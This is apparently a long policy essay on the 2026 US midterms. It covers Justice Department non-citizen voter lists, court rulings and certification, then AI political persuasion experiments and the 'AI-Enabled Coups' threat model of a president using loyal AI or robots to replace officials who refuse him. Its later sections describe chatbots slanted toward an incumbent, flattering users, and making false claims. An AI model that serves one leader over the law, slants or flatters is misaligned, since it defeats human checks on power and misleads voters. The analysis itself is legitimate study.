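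A ruling from Boasberg the same day may be a bigger obstacle. He found that neither the Justice Department nor DHS has statutory authority to give election officials lists of supposed non-citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*). Days after the election, the Justice Department moved to drop its California suit, arguing that the case was moot because officials had already counted the ballots (CBS News, 2026, *DOJ moves to drop its lawsuit*).

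The criminal investigation went on longer. In late October the Justice Department ordered Los Angeles County election workers to testify before a grand jury on 4 November, the day after the election. On 3 December the county announced that the department, which had already postponed the date, had withdrawn the subpoenas, but Essayli's office said the investigation was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas for Los Angeles County election officials*.

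The department charged 197 people nationwide in the two months before the vote. It opened only one new case afterwards, according to a Washington Post review cited in UA.News' *US Justice Department withdraws appeal over California voter rolls*. Prosecutors may have hurried to deter illegal voting, and Blanche says hundreds of investigations continue. But the drop would also fit a campaign meant mainly for publicity before election day.

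### Nevada and Washington

Carter noted in his ruling that the department had made similar claims in Nevada. Officials there found that 185 voters it had called non-citizens were citizens, according to Newsbeast (2026), a Greek news site summarising an Axios report.

On 26 October federal prosecutors asked Washington's secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, not to count ballots from 405 people until someone had confirmed their citizenship. Prosecutor Charles Neil Floyd said these people had cast about 1,500 ballots in past elections, according to KNKX's *Trump admin asks WA to hold ballots from over 400 alleged noncitizens* (2026). Hobbs had said earlier in the year that the state had only 15 cases of non-citizens voting between 1982 and 2025. Floyd argued that he had found only "a fraction" of the total because the state would not share its voter data. A federal judge had ruled in September that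 it didn't have to.

The department sent the names as a PDF of a printed spreadsheet, without addresses or voter ID numbers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Voter List Includes US Citizens, Washington Says*. Hobbs's staff found that the list included duplicates, US citizens, and people with no active registration. The letter also gave the wrong date for the election. Hobbs refused to hold back any ballot without individual proof that the voter was ineligible, though he did not claim to have settled every case.

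On 5 November, while counties were still counting, Judge Jamal Whitehead barred the department for 14 days from demanding that Washington officials set aside ballots because of a federal list. He also barred it from threatening to prosecute them for counting those ballots. The department said it had asked only for a "momentary" delay. The state later certified its results.

Politico's Gerstein and Cheney report in *Federal judge orders Justice Department to stop threatening election officials* that Judge Thompson's broader order, which barred the Justice Department from threatening election workers anywhere in the country, was short-lived. An appeals court suspended it in the week of the election, leaving most election workers outside California and Washington without that protection as they finished counting.

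### Alaska's two Dan Sullivans

In Alaska, Republican senator Dan Sullivan faced Democrat Mary Peltola and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. The state's Division of Elections had concluded that the teacher was running to confuse voters. A judge ruled that officials had no authority to require candidates to run in good faith, and the state's supreme court let the teacher stay on the ballot, according to *Alaska election certification explained if Trump-backed Dan Sullivan loses* (Mollman, 2026).

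In the last week of October, The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had tried to recruit candidates, including the second Sullivan, to split the senator's vote. Peltola denied involvement in efforts to deceive voters, and her campaign said it had "no involvement with either Sullivan campaign". The second Sullivan, a teacher, says he ran on his own because he was unhappy with the senator. If the report is right, people on Peltola's side tried to win votes by deception, and the administration had a stronger complaint here than in California.

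The department chose a poor remedy, though. It asked a federal judge to stop Alaska from certifying the race if the senator lost narrowly enough for voter confusion to have made the difference. Ballots are secret, so no investigation could have established which Sullivan each voter had meant to choose. Trump said he had ordered the suit himself. The department relied on the NVRA, which regulates voter registration, but did not allege Alaska had broken it. Michael Morley, a law professor at Florida State University, called the case "completely meritless".

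Alaska's voting system already offered some protection against confusion. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. Someone who chose the wrong Sullivan first could still have helped the senator by ranking him second.

Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the suit on 1 November because the federal government lacked standing to bring it, and the department appealed. Peltola then won 50.14 per cent of first-choice votes to the senator's 45.78 per cent, with 1.65 per cent for the teacher, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*. Her lead of about 12,000 votes was more than two and a half times the teacher's total, so the department abandoned its appeal, as KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting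 the clock for challenges and recounts* describes. The senator accepted the certified results on 24 November but said he hoped the state and federal investigations into the teacher's candidacy would answer the remaining questions.

### The monitors

Before the election the department said it would send about 1,000 monitors, its largest deployment ever, to all 50 states. That is an average of 20 per state, or roughly one for every 96 voting locations. The department said the monitors would be unarmed, could not interfere with voting and would not come from the FBI or ICE, according to The Korea Times. Election officials across the country reported few problems with voting, so the monitors probably caused little disruption, although their presence may have kept some voters away.

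### The results and Trump's reaction

Democrats won control of both chambers. Peltola's victory brought them to 56 Senate seats, nine more than before. About a week after the vote, they had won 254 of the 435 House seats, with a few races still undecided, according to The News International's *'Not Honest'* (2026).

On election night Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results and congratulated the Democrats on doing "a good job". On 9 November he asked on Truth Social whether anyone believed the election was "honest" and how the polls could have been so wrong. He blamed voting machines and claimed some early-vote "dumps" were so large that his side could not win, however many people turned out. He offered no evidence of a fault or a miscount, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Questions Whether US Midterm Elections Were 'Honest'* (2026).

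The polls did understate the Democrats' margin, by an average of about four points in the 27 races for senator or governor where the Pew Research Center compared polling averages with early results. That suggests a problem with the polls, but neither the error nor the large early vote totals are evidence of fraud. In Texas, James Talarico's early votes alone exceeded Republican Ken Paxton's reported total by about 148,000, which means only that Talarico won comfortably. Republicans control the state government, so Democrats would have had to rig an election that Republicans supervised.

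Trump's doubts had no apparent effect on the results, but many voters were ready to share them. In an October AP-NORC poll, only 45 per cent of Americans were confident that officials would count the votes accurately, down from 50 per cent in 2022.

### Certification and the new Congress

The clearest refusals to certify came from Republican board members in six Colorado counties, but the state still certified on time. At state level, Alaska's Republican governor, Mike Dunleavy, came closest when he told Newsmax on 19 November that he wasn't sure Peltola would be seated in January. He had no say in certification, which the head of the Division of Elections carries out, and his lieutenant governor, also a Republican, did not publicly express similar doubts. A governor does sign a certificate for each new senator, but Jeff Feldman, a law professor at the University of Washington, described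 this as typically a "ministerial act".

Even after a state certifies a winner, a majority of the House or Senate can decide that someone else won the seat, or that nobody did. Article I, Section 5 of the Constitution makes each chamber "the Judge of the Elections, Returns and Qualifications of its own Members". The Supreme Court limited this power in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), ruling that the House could not exclude a member whom voters had lawfully elected and who met the Constitution's age, citizenship and residence requirements. But the House can still dispute whether voters lawfully elected that person.

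The Senate has used this power in close races. In 1924 Iowa declared Republican Smith Brookhart the winner by about 755 votes, and more than a year later the Senate voted to replace him with Democrat Daniel Steck, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Colom Wins Mississippi Senate Race in Historic Narrow Victory*. In New Hampshire in 1974, a final recount put Republican Louis Wyman two votes ahead. A Senate panel spent weeks examining the ballots before the state held a new election, which Democrat John Durkin won by 27,000 votes (Higham 2026, *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*). Both results were close enough to give the Senate a good-faith reason to review them, but Section 5 does not require a close result.

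News From The States' *How the US House could overturn the midterm election results* (2026) raised the possibility in September that the House clerk could try to help the losing party by leaving winners off the roll. On 3 January 2027 the clerk of the outgoing House, chosen under the old majority, will call the roll of members-elect, who then elect a Speaker. At least 254 Democrats were elected, so the clerk would have to leave off 74 of them to give Republicans a majority. In a House divided 220 to 215, leaving off six members of the larger party would be enough.

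Speaker Mike Johnson has promised that "we'll administer the oath to everybody", as quoted in *120th Congress* (2026), the newsletter America 2.0's online tracker of threats to seating the winners. On 5 November the tracker reported no sign of an effort to keep anyone out, but its editors said they would raise their rating if Trump took back his acceptance of the results. He came close to doing so in a post four days later. Even so, Senator Sullivan's concession removed the most likely dispute over a seat.

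Section 5 could matter much more in January 2029, when a party could change the majority that rules on objections to electoral votes by keeping a few winners out of their seats. The clerk who calls the roll that month will normally be the one chosen by the Democratic House elected in 2026.

### AI in these disputes

AI seems to have played little part in these disputes. The California list, as the Justice Department described it, needed only ordinary database software. The clearest official mention of AI came from Martínez-Olguín, who referred to unidentified AI tools in her ruling on DHS officers' visits to voters' homes. Campaigns may have used AI to persuade voters, but researchers have to measure whether it worked through experiments because they can't tell from vote totals.

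The California case suggests that access to the data mattered more than software. Two analysts found serious errors in the list within about a day of getting it, but by then the department had been using it against the state for more than two weeks. AI could have shortened the analysts' work by hours, while a rule requiring the government to share such a list as soon as it relied on one would have saved weeks.

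AI might help the government more by making a weak list look stronger. Hobbs could easily refuse because the names came without proof, and Whitehead ruled against the department partly because nobody could be sure the people listed were ineligible. AI-written files on each voter, like those a mass challenger could produce, would have made the 405 names much harder to dismiss.

### How hard the test was

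The refusals before election day are the strongest evidence that the system worked. Carter, Gleason, Hobbs and the Supreme Court justices all acted before anyone knew how large the Democrats' margin would be. Polls in Alaska had Peltola only two or three points ahead when Gleason dismissed the suit. The justices had also sided with the administration in several other emergency cases, so they didn't simply oppose whatever it asked for.

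The calm after the election is weaker evidence. No disputed seat could have changed control of either chamber, so the department had little reason to keep fighting, and Republican officials had little to gain from refusing to certify. The election didn't show what the department would have done if its Alaska case had decided control of the Senate. If the presidency had been at stake, Trump or his chosen successor would have had far more reason to keep fighting, and state officials would have faced much more pressure.

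The best-known lists also went to states whose chief election officials were Democrats, who could refuse without angering their own party's voters. A secretary of state who agreed with the administration might have set the ballots aside voluntarily, and the voters would then have had to sue.

Mississippi was the closest Senate race. Democrat Scott Colom led Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by 43 votes at the end of election night, with thousands of mail and provisional ballots still to check, according to HeadTopics' *Why AP called Mississippi’s US Senate race for Scott Colom* (2026). Trump had carried the state by nearly 23 points in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026). The state has no recount law, so a losing candidate would have to ask a court to review the result. As officials kept counting, Colom's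 lead grew to 5,611 votes by 12 November.

A list like Washington's, with 405 names, would have had more than nine names for every vote in Colom's election-night lead. But most people on such a list would not have cast a ballot that counted for either candidate. On the California list, about 12,050 of the 20,930 people were on the voter roll. If the Los Angeles sample was typical, 28.8 per cent of those, or about 3,470 people, had ever voted. The table estimates how many more votes a Democrat would lose than the Republican if all 3,470 had voted and officials had left out their ballots.

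| How the 3,470 voters split | Votes lost by the Democrat | Votes lost by the Republican | Democrat's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 per cent for the Democrat | 1,909 | 1,562 | About 350 |
| 60 to 40 per cent | 2,082 | 1,388 | About 690 |
| 75 to 25 per cent | 2,603 | 868 | About 1,740 |

These are rough figures from a small sample, and some people who had never voted before might have voted this time. Still, a net loss of this size would have reversed Colom's election-night lead, but not his later lead or Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia. A federal list could therefore directly change the result only in a very close race.

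## AI persuasion in the hands of an incumbent

No campaign can afford a long private conversation with every voter, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold thousands of conversations at once. In experiments, these conversations have had a large effect on people's political views. The effect in an election would depend on how many voters were willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot, and a president might reach voters in ways that a challenger can't.

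### AI against expert persuaders

The toughest test so far comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with unusually persuasive people. Almost 7,000 people recruited online took part. In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

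The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
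| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The researchers also gave people £1 each and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than the control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised about 7 pence more. So the AI could change people's behaviour as well as their stated views, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than switching parties.

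### Candidates and campaign adverts

Voters usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. According to Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, about 1 in 10 participants in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with about 1 in 25 in the United States. They also report that a short conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television adverts from recent US presidential elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could be different in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

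Newer models seem to be more persuasive than adverts on policy too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference between chatbots and campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and about 19,000 people in all. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns.

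### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most persuasive chatbots give people a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use stories was less effective, and telling it to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than even the simple instruction.

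Training also made the chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind the most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. An incumbent's campaign, or anyone else's, could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without an AI company's permission.

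The 2026 experiments with debaters help explain why information matters. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Instructing a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that this instruction cut the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13.

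### How accurate the claims are, and how long the effect lasts

When an AI makes more claims, more of them tend to be false. In the 2025 British experiments, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate overall, but nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both that study and the one on candidates, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

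An incumbent has little to gain from ordering a chatbot to lie, but its mistakes would also do him little harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. In experiments where chatbots argued for political candidates, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. An AI tool checked the claims, so the size of the measured gap depends partly on the tool's accuracy.

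Most of the effect fades. After a month, about 36 to 42 per cent of it remained in the 2025 British study and about a third in the candidate experiments. In a follow-up of 2,782 people from the debater study, most of them contacted about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would get the most from conversations in the last few days before people vote, or from repeated conversations, which researchers have studied much less.

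### From the experiment to a close state

Participants in these studies were paid to have a conversation, but voters can ignore a campaign's message, and nearly all of them do. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms in 2025, offering $1 to anyone who talked to it, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them (about 0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

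Real campaigns have had similar response rates. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI-assisted texts to more than 1.1 million people it considered undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to WPR's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but no published test shows whether the texts won her any votes. Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for campaigns, had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages in the first half of 2026, one of its partners told KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). He said some people talked to its chatbot for hours.

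The following example is illustrative. Suppose an incumbent is losing a state of 5 million voters by 12,000 votes, close to Trump's margin of defeat in Georgia in 2020. The votes he gains on his opponent are

voters × share reached × share of those who engage × lasting shift.

About half of those who engage already support the president, but each opponent who switches narrows the gap by two votes, so these adjustments cancel out. The shift starts at 4 per cent, the American figure from the candidate experiments, and falls to about 1.3 per cent after a month.

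| Method | Share reached | Share who engage | Lasting shift | Votes gained on the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to a fifth of voters | 20% | 1% | 1.3% | 130 |
| Texts to three-fifths of voters | 60% | 1% | 1.3% | 390 |
| Texts to every voter | 100% | 1% | 1.3% | 650 |
| Texts to every voter in the last days | 100% | 1% | 4% | 2,000 |
| A slanted version of a chatbot that people already use | 50% | 25% | 1.3% | About 8,100 |
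| The same chatbot, in the last days | 50% | 25% | 4% | 25,000 |

Texting every voter instead of a fifth of them adds only 520 votes. Preventing the effect from fading would triple the gain, but the gain would still be only a sixth of what he needs. The share who engage has the most room to grow, because it starts at 1 per cent. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that showing their advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes, or roughly 2,200 for every 5 million people who saw it.

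The last two rows assume that people choose to talk to a chatbot. About half of American adults use one, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The article describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Surveys cited in Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* find that 10 to 15 per cent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, which would be about a quarter of all users.

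The estimates in those rows are probably too high. They assume that a general-purpose chatbot would argue as hard as one built for an experiment, and users would notice if it did. Chen and colleagues surveyed twelve academics and campaign professionals, whose median estimate was that a video advert has about 14 per cent as much effect in the real world as in an experiment. If the same were true of chatbots, the 25,000 votes would fall to 3,500.

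### What the president has that a challenger lacks

A challenger can buy the same software, but an incumbent can reach more people with it. A campaign has to persuade people to open its messages, while millions already have to deal with the government about benefits, taxes and passports. If an agency put a chatbot on its website and told it to praise the president, people who came with other questions might engage with it. That could raise the share who engage far above 1 per cent. But it would use public money for a campaign, and everyone who used the chatbot would have a record of what it said. Some would post screenshots, and staff who built it could object or leak its instructions.

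Government data would help an incumbent persuade voters less than people often fear. In the 2025 British experiments, tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Federal records could still help a campaign choose whom to contact, such as people who have just lost a job or received a payment, but most of them would ignore its texts.

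Influence over AI companies could matter much more. A president's appointees regulate these companies and buy from them, so he could press one to make its chatbot more favourable to him or more doubtful about the vote count. A company might comply without a formal order, to avoid trouble. In the first experiment of the 2026 comparison with campaign adverts, every chatbot argued for the side it was assigned.

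Even unintended errors by a popular chatbot can affect who votes. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools before the midterms. In October, 13.9 per cent of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to about one in ten. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the public version.

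Tests like this would also make a crude slant hard to hide, since a researcher can ask every chatbot the same question and compare the answers. A small slant would be harder to find. A chatbot might describe one candidate's record in more detail, or mention the other's scandals more often, without saying anything false.

### Convincing supporters that a lost election was stolen

An incumbent who wants to contest a loss needs his own supporters to believe that he won, whereas winning the state in the example requires him to change the minds of people who don't support him. His supporters already follow him and many would want to hear that he won, so far more than 1 per cent of them might talk to his chatbot. Those who believed it wouldn't have to be a majority, but there would have to be enough of them in particular districts to make local officials or members of Congress afraid to accept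 the result.

The fading effect would matter less too, because only 60 days separate the 2028 election from the count in Congress and the campaign could repeat its claims throughout. A chatbot would also be good at presenting a long list of suspicious-looking facts, which matters because the number of claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. In 2020, Justice Department officials spent two hours going through Trump's fraud claims with him one at a time. A chatbot could offer a doubtful supporter a new claim as soon as someone had disproved the last one.

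Correcting these beliefs is difficult. During the 2024 election, a campaign in Texas sent conservative voters information meant to increase their trust in elections. Thad Kousser and colleagues found that it did not raise voters' general confidence in elections or lower their estimates of how often non-citizens vote, although similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Large effects in the chatbot experiments could also disappear among the voters the messages are meant to reach.

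Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites experiments in which AI conversations led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which such conversations led people to adopt them. An election office could therefore offer a chatbot that explains the count. But a voter who trusts the president and distrusts election officials would be much more likely to use the president's chatbot. Trump also has an advantage that a new incumbent might not, because his supporters have had years to become familiar with his fraud claims.

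### Synthetic images and fake accounts

Trump has already shared AI-generated images that promote a third term, but these advertise an idea and don't claim to record an event. It would be much more serious if a government department posted a fabricated photograph of ballots in a dumpster the day after an election, because people might treat it as evidence from investigators. Local officials would then have to prove that no ballots had been thrown away while also finishing the count.

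Images and short messages are probably less persuasive than conversations. In the 2025 British study, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. But people can take in a post at a glance, and a president's posts reach a large audience, which news coverage makes larger. Labelling posts as AI-generated may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

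Fabrications can also discourage people from voting. Before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic primary, residents received calls in an AI imitation of Biden's voice telling them not to vote. WPR reports that the Federal Communications Commission responded by making AI-voiced robocalls illegal. The president appoints the commission's leaders, so this protection would be weaker if the incumbent's own allies made the calls.

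Fake accounts could make a claim seem popular. One person can now run many accounts that reply to strangers in different styles, and influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way conversations. People may not need to believe they are talking to a human to be persuaded. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be a person than when it identified itself as an AI. But a network of accounts adds the appearance of agreement. Someone who sees hundreds of supposed neighbours describing trouble at a polling place might believe it even if no single post is convincing.

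The experiments on conversations can't measure the effect of networks of coordinated accounts, because each participant talked to one partner. Platforms can limit these networks by checking identities and removing accounts that act together. If federal investigators normally help to expose such networks, an incumbent would have an unusual advantage, since he could tell his appointees not to investigate.

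### Opponents have the same tools

One objection is that both parties can use AI, so the effects should largely cancel out. Campaigns in both parties already use it. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a heavily Republican House seat in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The group behind the Wisconsin texts supported a liberal judge. Experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting the technology faster, but Democrats still won both chambers in 2026.

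Cheap persuasion might favour challengers. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote won, against about $100 for video adverts, although they could not find a way to reach enough people. A candidate who cannot afford television adverts might gain more from a chatbot than a president who is already on television every day.

The objection is strongest for campaign texts, where each side can contact the same voters and most will ignore both. It is weaker for chatbots on government websites, which a challenger can't use. It doesn't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that favours one candidate, because the other candidate can't correct it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that when rivals have equally good AI, power may move to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. An incumbent with influence over those companies would then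 have an advantage that opponents couldn't match by buying equally good AI.

Regular public tests could reduce that advantage. Researchers could ask the main chatbots the same questions about both candidates every week and publish any sudden change, especially one that follows a dispute between a company and the government. They would need many questions to detect a slight bias, and companies could help by publishing the instructions their chatbots follow on elections.

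## Whether AI could replace the officials who refuse

An incumbent who can't win over enough voters needs officials, lawyers and perhaps soldiers to help him stay in office. In 2020 most of the people Trump asked refused. Their refusals would matter much less if a president could hand their work to AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader could one day do this even in an established democracy. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy.

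### The argument

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. This spreads power through society, because these people sometimes refuse. Some researchers see human reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on rulers throughout history.

Advanced AI could do these people's work. The authors estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each working around the clock. Replacing soldiers would also require robots. The authors cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. They accept that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

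Developers could also train this AI to obey one leader. A leader has to earn a human official's loyalty and can lose it. An AI workforce loyal only to the president would put his orders above the law and the institution it worked for, so he could attempt a self-coup with very few human supporters. He might also keep power longer, since a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI than from people, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

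The claim about loyalty is the most open to doubt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think AI will be this loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make government systems follow the law. But leaders will want loyal systems. A president also has legal authority, so it is hard to specify when a system should stop obeying him, and in a war or other crisis officials might deploy systems without careful checks. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders the use of AI throughout the executive branch and tells developers to put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, AI takes over their work and the courts allow it.

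### How capable the AI would have to be

"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. The paper described such AI as far beyond the systems that existed then, though many researchers thought it plausible within five to ten years.

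AI has improved quickly since then, but unevenly across that list. By 2026 it could out-argue champion debaters in text conversations. Strategic planning may take longer. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a developer can check automatically whether code works, but political plans are harder to train on because they play out slowly in a complicated society. Anthropic's Claude reportedly played a part in the US raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Helping commanders choose targets is still far from replacing their troops.

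However, a president could make some refusals less effective with less capable AI than the paper describes, because doing the paperwork of a few hundred lawyers who have resigned is much easier than doing the work of an army.

### Whom a president could replace

The president directs most people in the executive branch and can dismiss many of them. He cannot direct or dismiss the state officials, judges and legislators who also refused in 2020, or the vice president. The table applies this distinction to the people Trump approached.

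| People | President's control over their jobs | Work he could give to AI | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyers | He can dismiss the leaders, who control most of the rest | Research, drafting and searching records | A person has to hold each office and sign for it |
| White House staff | Full | Advice and planning | Almost none, because they can only advise |
| Soldiers and federal agents | He commands them within the law | Surveillance and analysis, and perhaps armed force later | Limits on using troops at home and armed men at the polls |
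| State and county election officials | None | None | State law and state courts |
| Judges | None once appointed | None | The Constitution |
| Members of Congress | None | None | The Constitution |
| Vice president | None; he can't dismiss the vice president | None | The Constitution |

AI could not have given Trump the support he lacked among senior Justice Department officials on 3 January 2021. Jeffrey Clark was willing to sign the letter to Georgia, but Trump backed down when other senior officials threatened to resign. AI that handled research, filings and correspondence would make a mass resignation less disruptive, but no less embarrassing. A letter from a department whose leaders had just quit in protest would have carried little weight with Georgia's legislators, whether a person or AI had drafted it.

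A president could replace White House advisers with existing technology. Two advisers, Eric Herschmann and Pat Cipollone, argued with Trump about seizing voting machines. A president who disliked such arguments could ask a chatbot instead, and would probably get a more agreeable answer if its developers had trained it to please him. Forethought lists resistance to flattering the user among the qualities that developers should test in government AI.

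Replacing soldiers with robots is the most serious case, and it is unclear whether the law allows it. Davidson told Filan that US soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, so a president would struggle to get their help with a self-coup. But he thought current law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Filan mentioned the unitary executive theory, under which the president personally controls the whole executive branch. Davidson answered that the Constitution's design clearly limits a president's control over the military, but he was not confident that its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president. An unlawful order would still be unlawful if given to robots, but there would be no soldier who might refuse to carry it out.

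A president might need only a small part of the armed forces to carry out a coup. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Drawing on this argument, Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems could be enough if they were loyal to one person and the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing AI systems to stay out of a dispute therefore favours the sitting president.

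An AI system built to obey "the president" needs a way to recognise that the office has changed hands when a new president's term begins at noon on 20 January. If it relied on passwords or access keys, a former president who kept them could go on giving orders. An obvious precaution would be to make every presidential credential expire when the term ends.

AI could do much less about the refusals in the states. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about leaders automating institutions designed to check them, such as electoral commissions. A US president has no vote-counting commission to automate, but he could use AI to put more pressure on local election offices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour could let a president repeat the Fulton County investigation in every large county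 that voted against him.

### South Korea, December 2024

Trump never signed the order to seize voting machines, so nobody knows whether the military would have obeyed. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol did give orders to his commanders. He declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024, claiming he had to suppress an "anti-state" opposition that controlled the legislature, Newsday reported. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got through and voted to end martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

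According to Forethought's article on government AI, commanders who refused orders in this case probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Later trials suggest a more mixed picture. A Seoul court found that Yoon had ordered officers to force their way into the Assembly, "even by firing guns if necessary", and drag people out, meaning lawmakers. He also told the head of the capital's defence command, Lee Jin-woo, to carry on even if the Assembly voted against martial law, because he could declare it again. Yoon denied talking about dragging people out and claimed that the testimony was invented, but the court believed the officers, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026).

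The same officers had sent the troops. In September 2026 the court sentenced Lee to 15 years in prison and Kwak Jong-keun, who had led the army's special forces, to nine. Three other former commanders received between 10 and 18 years. The court found that the five had sent soldiers to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The national police chief, Cho Ji Ho, lost his job for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful.

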